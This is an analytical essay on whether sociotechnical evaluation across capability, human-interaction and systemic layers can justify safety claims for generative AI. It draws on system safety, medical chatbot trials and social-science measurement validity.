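# Whether sociotechnical evaluation can support safety claims for generative AI

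## The claim and the argument behind it

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, are computer programs that produce new text, images, audio or video on request, rather than sorting or analysing existing data. To build one, a developer trains a model on a very large collection of text or images until it can convincingly continue a passage or complete a picture. The developer usually then adjusts the model with further training ("fine-tuning") and may add filters that block certain requests or answers. Researchers generally use "system" to mean the model together with its fine-tuning and filters, and some extend the word to the finished product.

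People use generative AI systems for writing, design, help with medical work and companionship. The same systems can leak private information from their training data, reproduce stereotypes, help a fraudster imitate a relative's voice, or give instructions for making something dangerous. Safety evaluation measures a system's risks of harm, or the harm it has already done, and judges the result against a standard. Developers use the results to guide training, and run some tests repeatedly for that purpose. Governments, customers and the public want the results to provide some assurance that a system will not hurt people.

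In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (October 2023), Laura Weidinger and twelve colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that most safety evaluation of generative AI was too narrow. They proposed studying the people who use a system and the society around it as well as the model, and called this "a tractable approach to the robust and comprehensive safety evaluation of generative AI systems". The word "sociotechnical" reflects their view that a technology works as intended only when its human and technical parts work together. "Tractable" means feasible with the money, skills, access and time that evaluators have before a decision such as whether to release a product.

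"Safety" is a broad term here, so a claim to evaluate it comprehensively is a large one. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) define it as "the absence or successful mitigation of danger or harm" in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a follow-up by largely the same team. They note that AI researchers have sometimes used the word more narrowly. Their list of harms includes toxic and stereotyped content, false information, leaks of private or hazardous information, malicious use, the undermining of people's autonomy, and damage to the economy and the environment.

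### How an evaluation proceeds

In an exploratory evaluation, a researcher probes a system without a fixed test in mind, or watches how people try to use it, and may come away mainly with new questions. A directed evaluation has four steps: the evaluator chooses a harm, turns it into a metric, takes a measurement, and judges the result.

Bias in an image generator, for example, is too broad a concept to measure directly, so the evaluator has to choose something observable, commonly the association between gender and occupation. The evaluator might request several hundred pictures of nurses and of engineers and count how many show women. To judge those counts, the evaluator needs a standard, which could be equal numbers of men and women, the proportions in the actual workforce, or a limit on how far the system may exaggerate those proportions. Two evaluators with the same counts could therefore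 reach different verdicts because they chose different standards.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that each of these steps mixes technical choices with choices about values. An evaluator who settles on gender and occupation leaves out age, religion, disability and social class. The standard also depends on the use. A rate of factual error that people would tolerate in a creative writing tool may be far too high in a news application, even though the test and the score are identical.

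A safety claim is a statement that a system is safe enough for a specified use and period, by a specified standard. Getting from a test result to such a claim takes further argument.

### The source in system safety

The case for evaluating more than the model comes from system safety, a branch of safety engineering, and especially from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) argues against the assumption that a system is safe if none of its parts fail. Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that meets its production targets while releasing toxins into the surrounding area is reliable but unsafe.

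Her clearest example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned spacecraft. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals. This noise was normal, and the legs worked as specified. The onboard software registered the signals as a touchdown, as its own specification required, and shut off the descent engines, causing the craft to crash. Checking the legs and the software separately against their requirements would have found no fault in either. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident because the loss came from how working parts affected one another.

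People and organisations count as parts of a system too. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The first officer had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice, and the captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. Water then spread across a car deck that the designers had left undivided so that vehicles could drive through. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived without incident, so an inspector who looked only at the doors would have found the same fault on both voyages.

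Leveson explains that engineers can study parts separately only if they assume that each part works independently, behaves the same alone as in the whole, and combines with the others in simple ways. These assumptions hold for much of physics but fail for complex software and social systems, where parts feed back on one another. She concludes that "safety is a system property, not a component property". She has since restated the point for healthcare. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall, which is unsafe even though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

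Weidinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to generative AI. They treat the model as a component, and a good score on a model test as similar to a finding that the landing legs work. Software and people interact very freely in these systems, so Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI evaluation needs to shift its attention from components to whole systems, as safety engineering already has.

The borrowing is sound within limits, but Leveson herself relies mainly on design. She wants engineers to identify hazards, meaning system states that can lead to a loss, and to arrange the whole system, including its management, to prevent or control them. She is less hopeful about testing, and writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that engineers could once test a design thoroughly before use but that modern high-technology systems no longer allow it. So evaluators who follow her theory should examine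 the whole system, but they also have a reason to doubt that they can do so exhaustively.

### The three layers and who should run them

The 2023 framework sorts evaluations into three layers, each of which takes in more context than the last.

- The capability layer consists of tests of the model and its technical components in isolation, such as benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scored answers) and red teaming (deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a system fail).
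- The human interaction layer consists of studies of what happens to people when they use a system or meet its output.
- The systemic impact layer consists of studies of effects on institutions, the economy, society or the environment, some of which appear only when a great many people use a system.

Sociotechnical evaluation is safety evaluation that covers all three layers. For each layer, the table gives the methods that Weidinger and colleagues list, the parties they consider best placed to apply them, and their example of how one risk, the spread of dangerous scientific information, would look.

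| Layer | Methods | Best placed to run it | What evaluators would study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks, human ratings of outputs, red teaming | Developers of the model | Whether the model can output harmful biological information |
| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Developers of the application | How likely people are to follow instructions for a dangerous compound unintentionally, and how much difficulty a malicious user meets |
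| Systemic impact | Staged releases and pilots, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Governments, civic groups and other third parties | How a new biological hazard based on the information might spread |

This division of labour follows from what each party knows and has access to. Model developers know what they have built and control it. Application developers can adapt a system to a particular use, and they may hold data on what their customers do with it. Governments have a duty to protect the public over long periods, and outside bodies may know more than any AI company about finance, public health or the environment. No party is solely responsible for a layer. Weidinger and colleagues see good reasons for independent auditors to run capability tests as well, and want third parties to examine applications in high-stakes fields. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative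 AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a plain-language summary of the paper, places "designated public authorities" beside application developers at the human interaction layer. The full paper acknowledges that a single company often builds both the model and the application. That company then has the main responsibility for two of the three layers.

The layers can be evaluated in parallel. Economists can forecast a system's effects from comparable technologies before its release, while its developer is still running benchmarks. The layers also overlap. Red teaming is a capability test when it produces a list of failures, but it becomes a study of human interaction when the researcher records how hard the tester had to work to produce them.

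### Five premises

Leveson shows that testing components is not enough. The claim that evaluation at three layers is a tractable way to achieve comprehensive evaluation is much stronger. It depends on five premises, which Weidinger and colleagues do not set out as a list.

1. **Context decides whether a capability causes harm.** This is the premise from system safety. If the output of a model settled the matter, evaluators could stay at the capability layer.

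2. **Evaluators can validly measure harms at each layer.** Many harms are not directly observable through any single test. A metric therefore needs construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the harm it is named after, and external validity, the degree to which its result holds outside the conditions of the test. Weidinger and colleagues concede that some information always goes missing when an evaluator reduces a complex harm to a metric. They advise evaluators to ground metrics in research and expert knowledge, to compare different tests of the same harm, and to document what each test leaves out.

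3. **Evaluators can close the gaps in coverage.** Coverage is the share of relevant harms, uses, users and kinds of output that the evaluations examine. The team's own survey found it low, above all outside the capability layer and for anything other than text. Their proposals include adapting existing tests, transcribing speech or captioning images so that text-based tests apply, and using AI models to generate test questions or to grade answers.

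4. **Evaluators can do this at a bearable cost and speed.** The 2023 paper describes a trade-off between the cost of an evaluation and the realism of its results, and recommends a mixture of methods.

5. **The results can support a safety claim.** Even valid, broad and affordable measurements have to justify a verdict about a system in use, including uses and users that no evaluator has observed.

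The paper's support for these premises is uneven. On the role of context, it draws on decades of accident research and earlier studies of AI in workplaces, but on coverage and cost it relies largely on a plan. It describes both the gaps and the steps towards closing them as tractable, and claims that laying out the steps demonstrates the tractability of the approach, while granting that the work remains to be done. The list does show that evaluators need not invent many of the methods, which already exist in psychology, economics and the study of human-computer interaction. But someone would have to try the steps to find out how long they take for a real product and whether the answers arrive before the launch.

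### A weak and a strong reading

The weak version of the claim is that sociotechnical evaluation gives better evidence about safety than model tests alone. A stronger version says it gives enough evidence to call a system safe.

The weak reading requires only that context matters and that evaluators can carry out valid, affordable studies of at least some harms beyond the capability layer. It can hold even if coverage has large gaps, because one user study that reveals a harm every benchmark missed leaves the people deciding about that system better informed. The strong reading requires all five premises. Suppose an evaluator measures nine serious harms well but has no test for a tenth. The evidence would be better than before, but it would not show that the system is safe unless there were some other reason to think the tenth harm unlikely.

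System safety mostly supports the weak reading. The accidents Leveson analyses show that examining the parts is not enough. It does not follow that examining the parts, the users and the surroundings is enough, since evaluators may still overlook an interaction, or a new one may arise later. Much of what Weidinger and colleagues write makes only this weaker claim. They argue that judging whether a system is safe *requires* evaluation at all three layers, which leaves open whether such evaluation is sufficient.

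Other passages lean towards the strong reading. Weidinger and colleagues write that evaluation provides assurances of public safety, and that results from all three layers together amount to a comprehensive evaluation of a system's safety. "Comprehensive" could mean that an evaluation includes every layer or that it includes every important harm. In the 2023 paper, they promise the first and expressly deny the second.

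Weidinger and colleagues write that evaluation is "incomplete" and not "a panacea". Evaluators can examine only some forms of a harm, and they cannot test for failures that nobody has anticipated. Some effects are too small or too slow to trace with confidence. Some measurements would themselves do harm, such as a fairness test that requires people to disclose sensitive facts about themselves. Systems that developers market as general-purpose are also difficult to evaluate because nobody can list their uses and users in advance. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want other safeguards around evaluation: monitoring after release, quick redress for people who are harmed, and organisations able to delay or withdraw a system.

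These admissions rule out one version of the strong reading, in which a set of evaluations certifies a system as safe without qualification, but they leave open a safety claim in the narrower sense, limited to a stated use, standard and period. The follow-up paper moves towards this narrower sense. Rauh and colleagues argue that evaluators should assess risks in the many particular uses of a general-purpose system rather than in the system as such, and that safety evaluations are not general-purpose either. If so, confidence about one use does not automatically carry over to the next, and each new use adds to the evaluators' work.

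Rauh and colleagues also state that evaluation on its own cannot guarantee safe AI systems. Their abstract omits the claim of tractability that ended the 2023 abstract. Instead, it offers "low-hanging fruit" steps towards closing the gaps, notes the limitations of those steps, and ends with the limits of evaluation itself. The 2024 paper is mainly a review of existing evaluations, so its abstract had less reason to make a claim about the whole approach, and the omission should not be read as a retraction. In the body, they still describe the transcription of non-text output as tractable and conclude that a sociotechnical approach can evaluate the risks "holistically". They are more open than the 2023 paper about what the approach requires, warning that collaborations across disciplines need time, infrastructure and resources upfront.

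Weidinger returned to the problem of scale in March 2025 in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), written with co-authors from several universities and companies. They call the existing evaluation ecosystem insufficient, partly because static benchmarks have validity problems and partly because ad hoc, case-by-case approaches rarely scale. They are criticising current practice, and a more systematic programme might avoid these problems. But if safety depends on the particular use, evaluators cannot avoid some case-by-case work, and the fourth premise requires them to do it at a cost and speed that developers and regulators can bear.

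## Whether safety depends on the context of use

How much case-by-case work evaluators face depends on whether the first premise is true, that context decides whether a capability causes harm. Testing this premise requires distinguishing harm, hazard and risk, which people who write about AI often confuse. A harm is damage to people, property or the environment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes its definitions of the other two terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a condition that can result in harm, and a risk is a hazard combined with an estimate of the harm's severity and likelihood.

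One of her examples of a hazard is a language model whose answers favour some groups of people over others. To state the risk, an assessor might rate the severity as "critical", because discrimination or incitement could injure several people, and the likelihood as "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. A test of the model alone can find the hazard, but the two ratings depend on how people use the model. Biased answers could keep applicants from getting jobs if an employer uses the model to sort applications, but would do far less damage in a program that suggests rhymes.

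Like Leveson, Khlaaf separates safety from success at the intended task. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement would be that the car never crosses a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users to brake, speed up or swerve sharply. Nobody can check the safety requirement by examining the car alone, because it concerns other road users.

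### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer questions about AI safety at the level of the model alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about misuse. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, is otherwise an ordinary email, perhaps about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the model is never given. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails. They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Information on pathogens was already online, and the hard problems for an attacker were obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the result. Most of the questions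 an attacker would ask are ordinary biology questions. Even a model whose output was always true could help a propagandist, who would ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

The argument is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and other failures that don't involve misuse. They also accept that some content is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included nonconsensual sexual images of adults, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider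 a worthwhile trade, but blocking all emails would not be worthwhile. So whether a safeguard inside the model makes sense depends partly on how much legitimate use it would prevent.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argues that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the two titles suggest, since they also say that red teaming and training models to refuse requests have their uses. But O'Keefe is writing about where to put safeguards, while evaluators need to know whether a test of the model predicts what will happen when people use it. That is an empirical question, and medicine offers unusually direct evidence on it.

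### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor left medicine out of their argument, writing that studying models makes sense for understanding the harm from relying on faulty medical or legal advice. If context also matters there, the premise that safety depends on context applies well beyond misuse.

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at Oxford to test whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). The senior author, Adam Mahdi, suspected that straightforward medical questions poorly predicted how well chatbots worked for real patients, according to The Star (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026).

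Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each included irrelevant details about the patient's life and history, as a real situation would.

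The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta, or Command R+ from Cohere, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

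| | Model alone | Simulated patient using a model | Real participant using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The models contained far more medical knowledge than their users took away. The comparison with the control group is more damaging because it shows what the chatbots added to the resources people already had. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct course of action, and the overall rate of correct answers was 43.0%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. A claim that these chatbots are no worse than a web search is therefore consistent with the first result but contradicted by the second.

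In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, well below the 95% that the models achieved when given the whole scenario. Users often left out necessary information. The first message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Participants were also poor at picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants' final lists were shorter and only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

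Some of the fault lay with the models. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended part of an American telephone number and then the Australian emergency line. The failure was joint, much like the component interaction accidents that Leveson describes, except that one component also made mistakes of its own.

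Bean and colleagues checked whether two simpler tests could have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while people using it scored below 20%.

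They then compared the real participants with the simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o. If the simulation had matched real participants perfectly, the slope would have been 1, meaning that scenarios ten points harder for simulated patients would also have been about ten points harder for people. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. For naming conditions, they were zero or slightly negative, with wide margins of error. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

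This result counts against one simulator with one set of instructions. A better simulator might behave more like real people, but its builders would need evidence from real people to confirm that. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) also raises the possibility that the data used to train a simulated user affects the conclusions researchers draw about the assistant.

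The Oxford experiment also has limits. Its participants were healthy volunteers paid £2.25 to read about symptoms, and a frightened person in pain may behave differently. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which web searches may work unusually well. Because nobody was ill, the study measured decisions that could lead to harm rather than actual harm. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, makes the same point about an experiment in which raters judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers to self-diagnosis questions correct. That experiment did not measure how often anyone received a wrong diagnosis or late treatment.

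### Newer models and other users

The three models are old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They released a preprint in 2025 and published the journal version in February 2026. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether real users would benefit. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers responds to the complaint that the technology has moved on by citing studies of how newer versions handle triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. The researcher thinks these studies suggest that the same problems remain.

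In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 written cases in 16 variations each and found that it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. But in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the 52% comes from only four of those cases. They gave the basic version of those four cases to six recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the models underrated the urgency in 17% of answers.

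The format of the test strongly affected the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues required the tool to reply with one of four letters. In a separate experiment with their own asthma emergency scenario, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. On the four original emergencies, however, free text raised the apparent failure rate to 50%, because the models advised seeing a doctor the same day and the scoring counted this as too slow. So even a test that involves no user has a context, which its designers create when they choose its wording and answer format.

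Among other recent models, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 8% of high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, according to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* reports that both models generally did better on back pain when they received structured clinical information, the kind of information the Oxford participants often failed to provide.

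None of these four studies had members of the public talk to a chatbot. They update the Oxford result for newer models, but the evidence on how people use them still dates from 2024. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found a similar imbalance in ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on people's own accounts of their attitudes and use. The Oxford gap could be smaller for current models, since a chatbot that asked better questions would recover some of the symptoms people leave out, but testing this would require another trial with people.

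Results also depend on who the user is. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians drew up plans for 200 scenarios, and their adherence to medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after they read an AI system's recommendation.

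The tasks, models and measures differ too much from those in the Oxford study to show that training explains the contrast. The physicians also received a recommendation without having to describe symptoms in a chat. Expertise does not remove the danger either, since *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects in the same group of doctors. Even so, a claim that a model is "safe for medical advice" is too vague to evaluate until it specifies who will receive the advice and in what form.

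### Capabilities that seem dangerous anywhere

A sceptic could accept all of this but object that medical advice is the wrong test case, because some capabilities seem so dangerous that the setting hardly matters. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, few people would want to wait for a user study before restricting it. On this view, testing the model alone can settle whether it is safe.

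It can sometimes settle it in one direction. Suppose that a certain harm, H, can come about only if the model first produces a certain output, O, such as a working set of instructions. The probability of the harm is then

P(H) = P(O) × P(H | O),

where P(H | O) is the probability that harm follows once the output exists. Since that second factor cannot exceed 1, P(H) can never be larger than P(O). If testers show that the model almost never produces the output, they have put a ceiling on the risk by this route, whatever the context. If they show that it readily does, the risk could still be anything from negligible to enormous, because a test of the model says nothing about P(H | O). A capability test can therefore rule a hazard out more easily than it can show a harm.

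Even the ceiling depends on some facts about use. An output that appears once in a million conversations will appear about a hundred times in a hundred million. Attackers choose their requests to produce the output, so a rate measured on ordinary requests would greatly understate how often they get it. A test can also miss an ability the model has. Anyone who saw only the single-letter answers to the asthma case would have concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro could not recognise the emergency.

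When the test does find the dangerous ability, the safety claim depends on the second factor, P(H | O). Narayanan and Kapoor in effect argued that this was low for biological weapons in 2024 because the laboratory work was so hard. That may have been right at the time, but it depends on facts about attackers and models, and better models could make it false. Researchers have since run a randomised laboratory trial to measure how much models help with such work.

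A developer can also lower the second factor by design. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay on a personal blog, describes a hypothetical system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside is, the system can only classify food. This limit holds only while the developer controls the system. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other people can build whatever they like around it, and some may supply everything else the harm requires. An agent that acts without a user needs even less from its surroundings to cause harm.

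The sceptic is therefore right about some decisions. If the possible harm is catastrophic and the developer cannot control who uses the model or how, it is reasonable to withhold the model based on a capability test alone. This would be a precaution against a hazard, since the test does not establish how likely the harm is. If the developer could control who used the model and how, the same test result might justify a restricted release.

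Medical knowledge is the opposite case, because users need the capability and the hazard is a bad answer. A low score on medical questions is a good reason to expect bad advice, although some users in the Oxford transcripts steered a model away from its mistakes. The hazard can remain even when the score is high, because users can fail to get the right answer from a model that is able to give it.

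### The same error in a writing tool and a news service

A capability test can estimate how often a system states falsehoods. Weidinger and colleagues point out that whether those falsehoods mislead anyone depends on who uses the system, what they use it for, and whether the product labels its content clearly. Wider damage, such as to trust in the media, depends partly on whether there are institutions that check facts.

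In an invented example, a model writes that a named restaurant closed last month after its food poisoned thirty customers. The restaurant exists, but neither the closure nor the poisoning happened. The model makes errors of this sort in 2% of its answers, and two companies build products on it.

The first product helps people write fiction. The user wants a restaurant scene, expects the model to make things up, and will probably change the restaurant's name. An error would harm someone only if the writer kept the real name and published the passage, and readers took it for fact. Suppose this happens with one error in a thousand. The second product writes local news and publishes it automatically. Its readers expect facts, so many will believe the report and eat elsewhere. Suppose half of such errors cost someone money or damage their reputation.

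With these made-up figures, the writing tool causes harm in 1 of every 50,000 answers and the news service in 1 of every 100. The news service's risk is 500 times higher, even though the model, the error and the benchmark score are the same. An editor who caught nine out of ten errors before publication would cut the news service's figure to 1 in 1,000 without any change to the model. The writing tool would become riskier if people began to use it for memoirs or campaign leaflets. Its evaluator therefore has to find out what people write with it, because the product's name is weak evidence of that.

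The benchmark is still useful to both companies. If a new version of the model halves the error rate and nothing else changes, the risk in both products falls by half. But neither company can determine from the error rate alone whether its product is safe enough to release.

### Which claims need context

How much context a safety claim needs depends on what has to happen between the model's output and the harm.

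| Safety claim | Is a test of the model enough? | What else the evaluator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not produce content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children | Nearly | Which filters the product uses, and how many people will try to get round them |
| The model lacks an ability that a particular harm requires | Yes, if the testers drew out everything it can do | Whether new tools or further training could add the ability |
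| People can rely on the answers for a stated purpose | No | Who the users are, what they tell the system and what they do with its answers |
| The system does not make a form of misuse easier | No, unless it lacks the necessary ability | What attackers can already do, and which defences exist outside the model |

The first premise is therefore true of most safety claims a company would want to make about a consumer product, and of nearly all claims that people will be safe if they act on what a system tells them. It is weakest for claims about content that is harmful as soon as it exists and about abilities a model can be shown to lack.

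For the claims that do need context, evaluators have to decide which context to examine. Khlaaf recommends describing the specific conditions under which a system should behave properly, which automated driving calls an "operational design domain". Assessors can then look for hazards within those conditions and for ways the system might end up outside them. She argues that developers of general-purpose models had defined no such limits, and that the number of possible applications made evaluating the risks "intractable". Seven months later, Weidinger and colleagues described their own approach as "tractable". Both can be right if each evaluation covers one stated use, as Rauh and colleagues recommend, though a general-purpose chatbot would then need a great many evaluations.

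## Whether social harms can be measured validly

Each of those evaluations needs a measure of its target harm. The second premise is that evaluators can find valid measures at all three layers.

Some quantities are easy to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start with a person's height. A ruler gives a slightly different reading each time, so

measured height = true height + error.

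Averaging many readings brings the result closer to the true height if the errors are random, but taking more readings does not help if the errors lean one way. Men and women both exaggerate their height on dating websites, and men exaggerate more, so the average of even a million profiles would be too high and the gap between men and women too wide.

Social harms such as bias and misinformation are harder to measure because they are latent constructs, meaning that researchers cannot observe them directly and have to infer them from what they can observe. Operationalisation is the choice of what to measure in their place. For example, a researcher who operationalises social status as income will rank a wealthy artist who earns little far too low.

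A poor proxy can cause harm. US health systems used software to select patients for programmes that offered extra care, and many of these tools used the expected cost of a patient's care to measure need. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with similar needs, so their past care had cost less. In an analysis of one such tool, which Jacobs and Wallach discuss, Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients the tool selected were Black.

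That tool might have been reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of the same patient agreed, and still have measured the wrong thing. Unreliable measures are easier to spot. For example, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher with 26 years of experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Construct validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree that researchers have to argue for.

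### From a disputed word to a count

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things like ideology and democracy, which are as abstract and disputed as anything in AI. They have learned to treat what a word should mean and whether a procedure measures that meaning as separate questions. Machine-learning researchers often choose a procedure without first defining the word.

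Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then defines demeaning text by patterns a reader can find on the page, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. Each pattern becomes a variable, and an output's score is the number of times the patterns occur in it. The evaluator decides last whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers will read the outputs and count the patterns, and what instructions they will get.

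When a definition is explicit, people without technical training can object to it before anyone builds the test. An explicit definition also reveals choices that a finished score would hide. For example, adding up the patterns counts a comparison with vermin as no worse than a comparison with furniture.

Demeaning text has no true score to check a measurement against, so Wallach and colleagues recommend collecting seven kinds of indirect evidence.

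| Kind of validity | Question | A reason for doubt in the demeaning-text example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the results look reasonable? | The patterns do not include common slurs |
| Content | Does the measure capture the important parts of the concept, and only those? | It ignores text that calls disabled people "inspirational" |
| Convergent | Does it agree with validated measures of the same concept? | A classifier trained to find the same patterns gives very different counts |
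| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | The counts are almost the same as a measure of hostile text |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the measure? | The counts are no higher when the user's request mentions one of the groups |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know? | The counts are unrelated to user complaints, although demeaning text is a common cause of them |
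| Consequential | What happens because people use the measure? | A developer suppresses the flagged text and blocks members of the groups from writing about their own lives |

### Misinformation at the three layers

Weidinger and colleagues examine one harm, misinformation, at all three layers. They define it as the often unintentional spread of false, inaccurate or misleading information. In May 2023, for example, an AI-generated picture led several news outlets to mistakenly report an explosion at the Pentagon, and US share prices briefly fell.

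No single test could capture all of this, so they divide the harm into narrower concepts and look for a measure of each. The table gives the main ones.

| Layer | Concept | Method | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Factuality | Checking statements against Wikipedia or other references; sets of questions that invite common false answers | Whether anyone would believe the falsehood |
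| Capability | Credibility | Automated scores for image and sound quality; human ratings of realism | What viewers already believe, and whether they trust the source |
| Human interaction | Deception | Experiments in which people try to spot AI-generated or false content | How often people meet such content in ordinary life |
| Human interaction | Persuasion | Experiments that compare people's opinions with and without exposure | Whether the change lasts |
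| Systemic impact | Public trust | Surveys of whole populations over time | Which system, if any, caused the change |
| Systemic impact | Prevalence of synthetic content | Sampling what people read and watch; detection tools and hidden watermarks | Content that the detectors miss |

Factuality takes a lot of labour to check and the answers go out of date, even though it seems the most straightforward thing to measure. Checking works poorly where the facts are disputed or still emerging, as they were early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Some tests measure the share of statements that a cited source supports, but not whether the source is reliable. Factuality is also a weak guide to harm. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false but will fool nobody, and a genuine photograph can mislead many people if its caption is false.

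Weidinger and colleagues propose assessing the credibility of generated outputs as well as their quality. Automated image scores measure how closely generated pictures resemble a set of real ones, and critics have found that some of these scores match human perceptions of quality poorly. Weidinger and colleagues would also like to measure "newsworthiness", or whether an output matters to society, since a fake video of police violence may do more damage just before an election. They concede that newsworthiness is difficult to turn into a metric because it varies from place to place.

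Experiments with people come closer to measuring the harm, but much of this research tests whether people can tell AI-generated content from human work, rather than whether they believe something false. A reader may know that a chatbot wrote a paragraph and still believe all of it. The experiments have, however, revealed side effects that no test of outputs could show. For example, putting a warning label on some content can make people think that unlabelled content is more accurate than it is.

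At the systemic layer, tools for detecting synthetic content often do badly on languages other than English and on compressed or resized files, which are common on social media. A low count could therefore mean that there is little synthetic content or that the tools missed much of it.

The larger problem is that these measures do not combine into a valid measure of the overall harm from misinformation. To estimate how many people a system misleads, an evaluator would need to know how often it produces falsehoods, how many people see them and how many of those people believe them, all for the same system and the same users. The case study takes each measure from separate research on different systems and different people. Together, the measures are still more informative than any one of them, and they give evaluators a sensible list of things to study.

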